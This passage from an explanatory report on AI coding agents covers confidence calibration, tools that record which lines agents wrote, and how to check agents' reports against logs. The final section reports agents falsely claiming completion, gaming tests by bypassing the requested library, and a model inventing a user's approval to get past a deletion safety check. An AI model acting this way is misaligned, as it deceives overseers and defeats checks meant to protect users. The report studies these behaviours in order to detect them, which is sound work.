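If a model's own estimate is poor, a small separate program may be able to predict success from the trace. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built one that uses the probabilities the model gave to its own words at every step. It reduces them to 48 numbers of four kinds:

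- how confidence changes from one step to the next
- how steady it is within a step
- how high it is in the first and last steps
- how many steps the run has, and how long they are

Zhang and colleagues then fitted a logistic model, the same kind of simple classifier as a probe, on runs with known outcomes. One version drops most of the features to reduce the risk of fitting noise when there are only a few hundred runs. The table compares this version with simpler methods on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam). Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

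| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated confidence | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Word probabilities in the last step, with temperature scaling | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| Features of the whole run | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the trajectory features greatly reduced ECE but barely improved how well the scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Most answers there were wrong, and a method that learns this can reach a low ECE by giving every answer a low score, which temperature scaling can't do. The ranking gains on the other two tests are better evidence that the trajectory of a run helps predict whether its answer is correct.

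No single feature was best on every test. On GPQA, the first and last steps mattered most, while on SimpleQA the weights were spread more evenly. This makes it risky to train the program on one kind of work and use it on another. After training on SimpleQA, it did well on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.070, but poorly on GPQA, with 0.304. Training on a mixture of seven question sets helped. On GAIA, a test of general assistants that was not in the mixture, this version had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a version trained on GAIA itself. The GAIA-trained version ranked runs better, however.

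The method works only where developers can access the model's word probabilities, and none of the eight tests involved fixing code in a large project. Coding traces contain other signals that might serve the same purpose, such as repeated edits to one file or software tests that fail, pass and fail again.

### Training each step's confidence on the final outcome

A developer who can train the model can also use a calibration reward. The one Damani and colleagues used scores confidence in a single answer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) applied a similar reward to every step of a run, scoring the confidence at each step against the final outcome.

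The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, played ALFWorld and with each action stated its confidence that it would eventually succeed. In each of 120 rounds of training, it tried four tasks six times each. Each step was labeled Y = 1 if the attempt succeeded and Y = 0 if it failed. A step with confidence c earned 1 − (c − Y)², plus smaller rewards for using the right format and for keeping confidence away from the extremes or spreading it out. Training already included these attempts, so labeling the steps required no extra runs.

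Hathidara tried four versions of this reward, and ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the drop came from the agent learning how often runs fail. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, partly because failed runs last longer, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

The ranking also improved, but by less. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. For comparison, about 20% of all runs succeeded. The agent's overall success rate hardly changed, and an agent trained only to use the right format showed no clear gain.

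Hathidara then tested whether the agent had learned to tell hard tasks from easy ones or good attempts from bad. In ALFWorld, the improvement came from telling hard tasks from easy ones. When the same task had both successful and failed attempts, training did not detectably help the agent distinguish them. In a second game, TextWorld, training did help with this in the first few steps. For the login bug, the ALFWorld skill would help the agent predict that it will often fail at time-zone problems, but not judge whether this particular fix is wrong. This could help a developer choose which bugs to delegate, but would help little in reviewing the patches.

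### Routing work by confidence

A team could use such scores to accept patches with high scores automatically and send the rest to a person. In the results from Kaddour and colleagues, 28% of patches were good and the rest were bad, averaged over their three models. If a team had accepted every patch scored at 70% or above, it would have accepted 72% of the bad patches using the ordinary reviewer's scores, or 45% using the scores from the reviewer looking for bugs.

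| Review | Bad patches accepted | Bad patches sent to a person | Share of accepted patches that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accept everything) | 72 | 0 | 72% |
| Ordinary | 52 | 20 | At least 65% |
| Looking for bugs | 32 | 40 | At least 54% |

The last column shows the best case for both reviews because it assumes all 28 good patches scored above the threshold. Even then, more than half of the automatically accepted patches would have been bad.

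The threshold for review should depend on what mistakes cost. If a review costs C and reliably catches a bad patch that would otherwise cost L, a patch with probability p of being good needs a review when (1 − p)L > C, or p < 1 − C/L. With a $50 review and a $500 failure, the team should review every patch below 90%. This rule only works with calibrated probabilities. If the team corrected GPT's scores with Platt scaling, most would fall fairly close to the true success rate of 35%, because the original scores barely separated good patches from bad. Nearly every patch would then correctly go to a person, so the scores would save no work.

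The chance of failure also isn't enough to decide when a person should step in during a run. Lin and colleagues note that sending an email to the wrong recipient is harder to undo than opening the wrong file. They suggest estimating the gain from intervening, which is the expected value if someone steps in now minus the expected value if the agent continues. By this measure, an agent with a 90% chance of success may need approval before it deletes customer records, while one with a 40% chance can keep experimenting on a copy of the code.

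Scores may be more useful for choosing among several attempts at the same task. Suvarna and colleagues had models score 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each of 100 command-line tasks. A random attempt succeeded 42.0% of the time. Choosing the attempt that GLM-5.2 scored highest raised the success rate to 64.6%, while choosing by Qwen3.5-9B's own scores raised it to 54.2%. A perfect judge would have reached 85.0%. Most of the benefit came from the first eight attempts. The judges could read error messages and test output from each run, which probably helped. Their scores did not need to be calibrated, because they only had to find one good attempt.

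A team that wants to correct its agent's scores can start with a modest number of checked outcomes. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues found that a correction fitted to 25 runs improved calibration in about three-quarters of their trials, and one fitted to 200 runs almost always did. More outcomes did not improve the ranking. The correction treated early and late estimates alike and left most of the late overconfidence in place, so the team should check early and late estimates separately.

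Once the team uses the scores to stop runs, it no longer learns how those runs would have ended. It can keep measuring how accurate the scores are by letting a random sample of low-scoring runs finish, if they can't do any damage, and by reviewing a random sample of the patches it would otherwise accept automatically.

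## Authorship: tools that record which code an agent wrote

If the login fix causes trouble a year later, a developer will want to know who or what wrote the 12 lines, and why. Most would start with Git, which nearly all software teams use to track versions of their code. Git stores each set of changes as a commit, with an author's name, a date, a message and a unique identifier. The command `git blame` shows the last commit that changed each line of a file, and that commit's author.

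Like a cloud log, Git normally records an agent's work under the developer's name, because it takes the author's name from the computer's settings. Giving the agent its own account solves only part of the problem, since a commit has only one author field but its lines may come from a person and two models.

Agents can also identify themselves in a trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), this is more common than naming the agent as author, and some agents add a second trailer such as "Generated by: Claude". Trailers apply to the whole commit, so they don't show which lines the agent wrote.

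An authorship record fills that gap by showing which lines a person wrote and which AI model and session produced the others. It doesn't cover whether the code works, which documents the agent read or how confident it was. A record that credits all 12 lines of the login fix to a Claude model could be accurate even if the time-zone diagnosis was wrong.

### Agent Trace, field by field

Cursor designed Agent Trace so that different coding tools could exchange authorship records. Suppose the login fix occupies lines 40 to 51 of a file called `session.py`. Its record would look like this:

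| Field | Entry for the login fix | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Version, ID and timestamp | 0.1.0, a random identifier and the time | Identifies the record and its format |
| Version control | Git, with the commit's identifier | Fixes the version of the file that the line numbers refer to |
| Tool | The coding agent's name and version | Names the program that made the record |
| File path | `session.py` | Locates the file |
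| Contributor | "ai", with the model's name | Gives the origin of the lines |
| Range | Lines 40 to 51 | Locates the lines |
| Content hash | A short code computed from those lines | Helps a tool find them if they move |
| Conversation link | A web address | Leads to the prompts and replies behind the edit |
| Related links | Addresses of the session or a single prompt | Adds detail |
| Metadata | Anything the tool's maker wants to add | Holds extras, such as the undefined confidence value |

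Many of these fields are optional. A record can omit the contributor, and it can omit the commit identifier, in which case its line numbers refer to no particular version of the file. The format's formal definition requires a two-part version number, such as 0.1, but Cursor's full examples use 0.1.0, so a strict checker would reject those examples. This suggests that few people have checked real records against the definition.

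The contributor can be "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". "Mixed" covers both AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited, and it doesn't show how much each wrote. If the developer renames a variable on line 44 before committing, one tool might mark only that line as mixed, while another might mark all 12 lines. The format allows both, so the two tools would report different amounts of AI code for the same edit.

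The content hash has a similar weakness because it covers a whole range. The hash still matches if someone moves the 12 lines unchanged to another file, but changing one character breaks the match for all 12. A formatter, a program that tidies spacing and line breaks, could break many matches at once.

The record links to the conversation instead of containing it. When Cognition, the company behind the Devin agent, backed the format in January 2026, it said that conversations can be too long to store in the record and that a link keeps personal or sensitive information out of it. But the link is useful only while somebody keeps the conversation at that address. A team that closes its account with a vendor could lose the conversations that explain its code and be left with only the line labels.

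### From a line to its author

To find out who wrote a line, a tool uses blame to find the commit that last changed it, opens the trace record for that commit and file, and looks for the range that contains the line.

The last step requires the line's old number, which blame can also supply. If a colleague adds ten lines above the login fix, line 42 becomes line 52. Blame still finds the right commit, but the record for that commit covers only lines 40 to 51, so the tool has to search for 42.

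If the colleague later re-indents the file, blame will point to the commit that changed the indentation, and the search will miss the agent's record. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites earlier work showing that blame assigns lines to the wrong commit more often than a version of blame that tracks individual words and symbols.

Cursor left several practical matters to implementers of the format. They can store records as local files, database entries or something else. When an agent runs a script that generates code, Cursor advises crediting the agent and suggests, for example, comparing the files before and after the script runs.

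Rebases and squash merges can leave a trace record pointing to a commit that is no longer in the project's main history. A rebase replays commits on top of newer code and gives each one a new identifier, while a squash merge combines several commits into one. Cursor notes that Jujutsu, another version control system, has change identifiers that survive a rebase. For Git, Cursor expects developers to try different solutions.

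The format excludes judgements of quality, legal ownership, and the training data that may have influenced the code. A company could not use its records to determine whether it owns the login fix.

Cognition listed Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel, Git AI, Google Jules, Amp and OpenCode among the backers. It also predicted that agents would perform better if they could read the conversations that produced existing code. As evidence, it cited reported gains of up to 3 points on the SWE-bench coding test when models keep their own earlier reasoning and tool calls. This is weak support, because an agent's reasoning and tool calls from its current task are likely to be more relevant than an old conversation.

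Adoption seems to be at an early stage. In April 2026, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommended that teams assess the format and named Cline, OpenCode and Git AI as early adopters. In November, the specification was still a request for comments at version 0.1.0.

### Git AI: agents report their own lines

Git AI is an open-source extension to Git that records authorship as the work happens. It depends on hooks, which are commands that a coding agent's harness runs automatically at set moments:

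1. Before and after an agent edits a file, a hook alerts Git AI, which saves the difference and marks it as AI or human.
2. When someone commits, Git AI combines these differences into a log that links line numbers to agent sessions.
3. It attaches the log to the commit as a git note, which is text that Git stores beside a commit without changing it.
4. If a rebase or squash later replaces the commit, Git AI rewrites the log and attaches it to the new one.

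A developer can then run Git AI's version of blame, which shows the agent's name beside each line it wrote. The note for the login fix would list `session.py`, a session identifier and lines 40 to 51. It would also record the model, the developer who gave the instruction, and how many lines the agent wrote and how many remained, for example 30 written over several attempts and 12 kept.

The difference between those figures is one reason the tool exists. According to Git AI's account of its origins, its founder tried to find out how much of his own code came from AI. Cursor and Claude Code counted the lines they had inserted, but the totals were never close to the number GitHub, the code-hosting site, recorded for the same period.

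Git AI's makers call detecting AI code from its appearance an "anti-pattern", meaning a common but bad solution. Their tool links agent sessions to lines of code using hooks, through which the harness reports each edit. These links are instrumented, whereas a trailer that the model types into a commit message is only a declaration. Hooks don't capture edits made outside the agent, so Git AI would probably credit a developer with code they pasted from a chatbot's web page.

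The AI share also depends on how mixed lines are counted. One sample in the documentation has 76 AI lines, 28 human lines and 5 mixed lines. Its AI share is 70% if the mixed lines count only towards the total, and 74% if they also count as AI.

Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* answers the question "How accurate is Git AI?" by describing the method, with no error rate. The company's bug fixes are more informative. Git AI's *Changelog* describes these failures, all of which it reports having fixed or provided a way around:

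| What happened | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| Copilot, Codex and Cursor changed or added names for their editing tools | Their edits went untracked without any warning |
| An agent created files by running shell commands | The files initially lacked proper attribution |
| A few lines fell between two AI edits | Git AI credited them to a person |
| Data from an old prompt remained after a session | Notes on human-only commits included an AI prompt |
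| A project received about 1,000 commits an hour | Some users' notes never reached the shared copy |

Git AI's *Improved Attribution and Harness Engineering* adds that several teams lost notes or got wrong ones after squash merges, rebases and contributions from forks. The company has since rewritten this part of the program and now tests it with random sequences of history changes.

Most of these failures would make AI code look human or leave it without a label, so a team should probably treat the reported AI share as a minimum. Random tests of history changes can't catch an edit that the hooks missed.

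### A neutral tool inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI hired Git AI's founders to work on Codex. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), which summarises Paul Sawers's report in The New Stack, describes their task as building tools that show companies how well agents perform and what the companies get for their spending. Git AI's site now carries the banner "Git AI is now part of OpenAI".

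Below that banner, Git AI's *Codex Analytics shows you what AI costs* still argues that OpenAI's own dashboard measures usage and cost but not value. The founders will presumably fill that gap. In November, OpenAI also announced that it would buy Pierre, which makes a code-storage service and tools for reading and reviewing changes.

OpenAI, the maker of Codex, therefore owns Git AI, a tool that companies can use to compare Codex with Claude Code and Cursor. OpenAI could distort the comparison without intending to. Each time a rival changes its software, someone has to update Git AI, and until then the rival's edits may go unrecorded. If fixes for Codex come first, Codex will have the most complete records, and some of its competitors' code will look human-written.

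Other developers could maintain an independent version of Git AI, because its code is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, it works offline and its note format is public. But the notes follow Git AI's own standard rather than the Agent Trace format, so a program built for one would need a converter to read the other.

Git AI stores developers' conversations with coding agents outside Git, on the developer's computer, in Git AI's cloud or on the customer's own server. Customers that chose the cloud may now be storing their staff's conversations with Claude on a service owned by OpenAI.

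### Entire's Checkpoints

Entire, a company founded by GitHub's former chief executive Thomas Dohmke, released an open-source tool called Checkpoints in February 2026. Its main purpose is to preserve the whole session behind a commit.

Checkpoints uses hooks in both the agent and Git. When a developer commits, it saves the prompts, the agent's replies and a list of changed files to a separate branch, a parallel line of history, to keep them out of the project's code. It then adds an "Entire-Checkpoint" trailer to the commit message with an identifier for the saved session. A developer who distrusts the login fix could use the identifier to look up the session and find that the agent never reproduced the fault.

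A trailer normally survives a rebase because the commit message is copied, whereas a git note stays with the old commit unless software moves it. A squash merge writes a new message, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI involvement in security fixes, points out that this message may omit the original trailers.

Storing sessions in a Git branch conveniently keeps them with the project, but anyone who can read the branch can read the sessions. A public project that uploads its checkpoint branch publishes its developers' prompts, which may include details they did not mean to share.

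| | Agent Trace | Git AI | Entire's Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Data format | Git extension | Command-line tool |
| Main record | Line ranges and their contributors | Line ranges and their sessions | Whole sessions and their commits |
| Storage | The implementer decides | Git notes, with conversations elsewhere | A separate Git branch |
| Link to the commit | Commit identifier in the record | Note attached to the commit | Trailer in the commit message |
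| After a rebase | Undefined | Git AI rewrites the note | The trailer normally survives |
| Main developer | Cursor | Git AI, now part of OpenAI | Entire |

SpecStory and Cursor's sample code for Agent Trace are simpler options. SpecStory saves agents' conversations as text files in the project folder, which preserves the prompts but doesn't label individual lines. Cursor's sample code records an agent's file changes and stores the results.

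### The dispute over disclosure

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, describe a dispute over a proposed change to an open-source media player. The change touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor replied that they had used AI only for autocompletion. No commit carried an agent's signature, so the evidence could not show who was right.

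*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that reviewers rarely have line-level records of authorship, so they infer it from descriptions, tests and the contributor's behaviour. Supporters of disclosure want to spare them this guesswork. A label could help reviewers decide how closely to read the code, and help a project find related code if one model turns out to make a particular kind of mistake. Some projects also have a legal concern, because contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the copyright status of AI output is uncertain.

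Opponents reply that the person who submits the code is responsible for it, whatever tools they used. Calling a program a co-author credits it for work it can't be held responsible for, and puts a company's name in the project's history. Labels may also lead reviewers to reject code without reading it, which would penalize honest contributors and teach others to hide their tools. Maintainers can do little to prevent such hiding because, as *AgenTag* (2026) observes, they can't reliably enforce disclosure rules.

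The argument about responsibility seems right, but reviewers still need the information. A trailer that names the tool without calling it an author would address much of the objection.

The Linux kernel's guidance for coding assistants asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" trailer with the tool's name and model version. AI agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" trailer, which a person uses to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The human submitter has to review all of the code and take responsibility for it. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, argued in early 2026 that documentation can't solve the problem of careless AI code because the people who submit it won't label it.

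Other projects have different rules. In October 2025, Fedora's council required contributors to disclose AI use when a significant part of their work comes unchanged from a tool. Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU decided to decline them in 2025, mainly because of legal uncertainty.

Toolmakers' default settings may matter more than any of these rules. Horikawa and colleagues report that users can replace Claude Code's trailer with any text and can turn Cursor's off. Microsoft changed the default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases of its editor, Visual Studio Code.

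*The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) offers some evidence about the effect of defaults. Among 13,617 commits that mentioned an AI tool, the odds of explicit attribution were 27 times as high for commits that mentioned Claude as for those that mentioned Copilot. If, for example, 5% of the Copilot commits had explicit attribution, about 59% of the Claude commits would. Developers who choose Claude may be more open about using it, but a simpler explanation for much of the gap is that Claude Code automatically adds a trailer to commits.

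The study also found explicit attribution in 29.5% of the 14,300 commits it analysed. This is not the share of AI-assisted commits that disclose AI use, because most of the other commits merely mentioned a tool, as in "add Copilot support", and a person could have written that code without any AI.

### How many agent commits have labels

Measuring missing labels requires a project whose true authorship is known. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes one, a computer-checkable proof of a theorem from quantum complexity theory. Agents wrote all the code and made all 2,778 commits.

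| How the commit appears in Git | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under an agent's own account | 464 | 16.7% |
| Under a person's account, with an agent trailer | 324 | 11.7% |
| Under a person's account, with no sign of an agent | 1,990 | 71.6% |

Anyone who relied on these labels would have credited people with nearly three-quarters of the commits. The agents were hidden unintentionally, because in the early stages they ran on developers' computers and used the names already in Git's settings. The team set up agent accounts and trailers only later. That single setup decision made most of this record wrong, though other projects may have much better or worse coverage.

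Larger datasets show the same problem less precisely. AIDev is a collection of pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project), each labelled by origin. Horikawa and colleagues cite a check of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human, which found explicit signs of an agent in 5.0% of them. The check could not detect agent use that left no such sign, so the true error rate may be higher.

A label can also credit an agent with code it didn't write. *Agents on the Patch Path* treats every trailer as a declaration, because anyone can type one and a person may have a name that resembles a tool's. Even a correct label on a pull request can cover changes the agent didn't make, because it doesn't show who made each change. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code were changed further, for example to fix bugs or match the project's style.

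### Guessing the author afterwards

Software might recover missing labels by recognising how agents write. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects. They used existing signatures to label commits from five agents, removed the signatures, and trained detectors to identify the agents' commits in projects outside the training data.

The best detector had an AUROC of 0.859, so it ranked agent commits above human ones fairly well. However, only 5.9% of commits came from identified agents, and at that rate no more than 33% of the commits it flagged came from those agents. The true share of agent commits among those flagged may be somewhat higher, because some commits in the "human" group could be unsigned agent work.

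A good ranking can produce so many false alarms because agent commits are rare. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 85% of agent commits and wrongly flags 15% of human ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 85% of its flags would be right. In 1,000 commits with 59 from agents, it would correctly flag 50 and wrongly flag 141, so only 26% of its flags would be right. *AgenTag* reports an F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, of 0.85 for identifying AI-written pull requests from their text. It used equal numbers of AI-written and human-written pull requests, so the score would not apply to an ordinary project.

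The detectors of Horikawa and colleagues also relied more on commit habits than on the code, with message length and the size of the change supplying most of the signal. In a typical project, the median commit message had 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people, so a developer can remove much of the evidence by shortening the message. One detector trained without Claude Code commits scored 0.524 on them, barely above guessing. Another detector's score for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months as fewer commits used a familiar message template.

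This supports Git AI's decision to record authorship during the work. Horikawa and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suggest using detectors only to choose which commits a person should look at first.

### How accurate are labels for individual lines?

No published test appears to have measured how often Git AI, Entire's Checkpoints or an Agent Trace implementation attributes code to the right contributor. The studies above examined commits and pull requests, and a tool could label most of those correctly while mislabelling many lines within them.

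Researchers could test these tools by having people and agents write code in the same project, including code from scripts and code pasted from a chat window, and keeping their own record of who wrote each line. They could then edit, reformat, rebase and squash the work, and check the tool's label on each surviving line against that record. They would need to decide in advance how to label lines of mixed authorship, since reasonable observers may disagree about who wrote a line after a small edit.

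Session records could help researchers check a dataset's labels against what happened during the session. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes SWE-chat, a dataset that links agents' conversations to labels for each commit. Most larger collections, including AIDev, have only the information attached to commits and pull requests, so researchers can't check their labels this way.

Even with better labels, the comparisons companies want to make would remain uncertain. Git AI's customers can see how much of each agent's code survives after release. Rahman and colleagues studied code survival using 854,139 lines from 215 projects, and varied nine decisions about how to measure it. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. But lines in the same project often change together, and only 3 of the 22 versions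 found a difference after accounting for this.

Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. The choices changed the size of this difference but almost never its direction. But the labels came from information attached to pull requests, so people may have written some of the "agent" lines.

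## Reliability of the record: false reports, missing entries and tampering

When a developer reads "All 48 tests pass" in the login report, the agent may have reported something untrue, the log may lack an important entry, or someone may have changed the log after the run.

| Fault | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False report | The test output says "47 passed, 1 failed" | Comparing the report with the log |
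| Omission | The tests failed twice before they passed, and the log holds only the last run | A second record from another program |
| Tampering | Someone changes "47 passed, 1 failed" to "48 passed" in the stored log | A hash or signed copy made before the change |

### Reports that contradict the agent's own records

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents. Ten tasks called for a new agent, ten for new features in an existing one, and five for a better score on a benchmark. The coding agent could test its work on some visible cases, and the researchers then ran the finished agent on hidden ones.

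They also compared the builders' final reports with records of the builders' actions, files and feedback. The records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 reports on the benchmark tasks. AI agents labelled the failures and the researchers reviewed the labels. With so few reports, the 95% interval for the new-agent rate is about 7% to 28%.

All nine false reports claimed that the work was complete, and no report of partial failure conflicted with the records. A reader with limited time should therefore start with the reports of full success.

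A report can match the agent's records and still mislead, because comparing the two can catch only the errors that the records contain evidence of. Eleven of the new agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases when development ended, but they averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. A builder that truthfully reported its 90 would not count as contradicting its records. The claim-checking tool claimproof counts every wrong claim of success, and its figure is much higher. Of 18,008 runs that ended with a confident claim of success, 69.8% had not fixed the problem according to the projects' own tests. The number comes from the tool's maker, and the tasks differ from those in *AgentSWE*, but much of the gap probably comes from claimproof's broader definition.

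The delivered agents misreported their work more often than their builders did. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered new features, the resulting agent reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. One documentation agent left four of its five required kinds of output empty on every hidden case, but it declared its run complete and passed every automatic validity check. By contrast, an agent that achieved none of the five outcomes in a crash-recovery test said that it was blocked. It scored 4 out of 100, including 2 points for honest reporting.

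### A true report about the wrong thing

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, studied whether an agent that passes the tests has delivered what the user requested. Two agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had to rebuild a data table for websites as a reusable library in a different programming framework. The researchers scored the result with 222 tests, which ran through a demo page because a library shows no behaviour until a program uses it.

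In 6 of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them and see which failed, but could not see how they worked. Half of those 12 runs included an instruction to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The researchers checked whether the demo used the library for selection, sorting, resizing and grid navigation, or had its own copy of the code.

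| Model | Tests available | Score out of 222 | Runs where the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 165 to 189 | 0 of 3 |
| | Yes | 222 every time | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 148 to 173 | 0 of 3 |
| | Yes | 161 to 222 | 5 of 6 |

The one GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 never used the tests available to it. The agents without tests built no demo, so they had nowhere to put a second copy of the code, which partly explains the zeros in the table. Their libraries were real but incomplete.

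To confirm the result, Ma and colleagues applied the removal test for dependence to code instead of a source. They disabled parts of each bypassed library and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run, the same change to a library that the demo did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

Another GPT-5.5 run reported "222 passed" and said it had built a reimplementation with standalone table components. The whole product was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library. The researchers scored the run at 221, so the test count was nearly right, but the description of the product was seriously false. Someone who checked only the test count against the log would have missed this. The study covers two agents and one task, so it can't show how common the problem is.

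### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Developers publish some measurements of false reports in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task in an automated audit of its behaviour. The audit covers little of very long tasks and of several agents working together, where people rely most on reports. Anthropic announced the model's successor in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

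Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found a few invented approvals. In one case, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model made up a quotation in which the user gave it. Workarounds of this general kind appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A search of the log for the approval would find the invented one, so a reader would have to compare the quotation with the user's messages to detect the fabrication.

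An earlier system card, from June 2026, reported mixed results for the previous model. Digital Applied (2026), an analysis of that card, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. But *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes the card's review of 886 real sessions inside Anthropic, where the same model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A low rate of dishonesty on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model's reports from everyday work are reliable.

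In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after each answer, listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and saying whether it did. The training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so if it misbehaved in a quarter of them, for example, it failed to confess about 18% of its faults.

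A confession is still the model's own statement, and it can include only faults the model has detected. If an agent mistakes an old test result for a new one, its confession will omit that mistake.

### Comparing a report with the log

The comparison works one claim at a time:

1. Split the report into claims and keep those about actions or observations. "All 48 tests pass" stays, while the time-zone diagnosis needs a different kind of check.
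2. Write down what the log should contain if the claim is true. Here, that is a command that ran the whole set of tests after the last edit, with 48 passes and no failures.
3. Look for that entry among those that the harness wrote, ignoring the agent's own messages.
4. Compare the details, including the version of the code.
5. Mark the claim as confirmed, contradicted or without a matching entry.

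Small differences in the log can change the result.

| What the log of the login fix contains | Result for "All 48 tests pass" |
|---|---|
| Last edit at 10:06, tests at 10:07, "48 passed" | Confirmed |
| Last edit at 10:06, tests at 10:07, "47 passed, 1 failed" | Contradicted |
| Tests at 10:05, "48 passed", last edit at 10:06 | Out of date, because no test ran on the final code |
| Two failing tests deleted at 10:06, tests at 10:07, "48 passed" | True but misleading |
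| No test command | Undecided until someone rules out a gap in the log |

A model can find the claims and propose matching entries, but ordinary software should compare the numbers and times where possible. Deleted tests are the easiest case to miss because the report and the test output agree. To catch them, the checker must also compare the list of tests before and after the run.

An agent's report can be checked more reliably against a record kept outside the agent. For tasks based on the coding agent OpenHands, *AgentSWE* used a separate ledger of outcomes alongside the agent's own observations. Reviewers could then compare the report with what had changed, even if the agent had misread its tools' output.

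### Test results attached to a commit

Some tools, such as attest from CorvidLabs, store the evidence next to the code by adding a record to a Git commit. The record includes the reviewer, such as "agent:claude" or "human:leif", whether the tests passed, and whether a person approved the change. It can also include a confidence value, a verdict ("proceed", "review" or "block") and a signature. Before merging the code, a team can run a command that fails if the record breaks the team's rules, for instance because no person approved the change.

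The weak point is how the test result gets into the record. According to CorvidLabs' *CLI reference*, whoever creates the record adds the option `--tests-passed`, so an agent could add it without running any tests, and the record would look normal. The `--human-approved` option works the same way, so a model could also record a user's approval that it had invented.

CorvidLabs' own project avoids much of this problem. Its continuous integration (CI) service, which automatically builds and tests new code, writes the record only after the tests succeed. In the terms used for provenance links, the test result is instrumented instead of declared. However, these CI records are unsigned, so anyone who can write to the project's notes could create one under the name "agent:ci". A team that relies on them should require a signature made with a key that only the CI service holds.

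Other tools run their checks before the agent can finish. One of them, dunnit, adds a hook to Claude Code that runs when the agent tries to stop. If a check fails, the hook prevents the agent from stopping and gives it the evidence. One check looks for deleted tests. A person who has reviewed a deletion can allow it with a command-line option. The tool's maker kept this option out of the settings file so that the agent can't grant itself exceptions.

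BeforeDone is a similar guard against stopping too early or relying on out-of-date evidence. According to its documentation, it is neither a sandbox nor an "attestation boundary", so a team should not expect it to stop an agent that tries to work around it. Stop hooks also put the checks inside the agent's loop, and Ma and colleagues saw agents in that arrangement satisfy the tests but neglect the request. A team that uses stop hooks should keep some checks that the agent never sees.

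### Missing entries

A hook records only the events that trigger it. For example, gitvow attaches a note when an agent makes a commit during a Claude Code session. The note lists the files in the commit and those the agent wrote in that session. If the agent edits the files and the developer commits them later from another window, the hook doesn't run and the commit gets no note.

Many hooks also fail quietly by design. A plan for a commit hook in Traces, which stores agent sessions, specifies that it "falls through silently" if it finds no matching session, because it should never block a commit. Developers would soon remove a hook that stopped their work, so this is a sensible choice, but it makes a missing note ambiguous. A commit without a note could mean any of these:

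- No agent worked on the code.
- An agent worked on it, but nobody had installed the hook.
- The hook ran but found no matching session.
- The note exists, but the reader's copy of the project lacks it.

The last case can easily happen by accident. CorvidLabs' *CI integration* warns that an ordinary checkout does not fetch these notes, so users have to request them separately. A hook could reduce the ambiguity by writing "no session found" instead of nothing.

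The same ambiguity affects the login report. Suppose agents write 1,000 reports saying that all tests pass, and in 30 cases they never ran the tests. If the log misses 2% of real test runs, it will also lack an entry for about 19 of the other 970 reports. Of the 49 reports with no matching entry, 19 would come from agents that had run the tests, so an accusation based on the missing entry alone would be wrong about 39% of the time.

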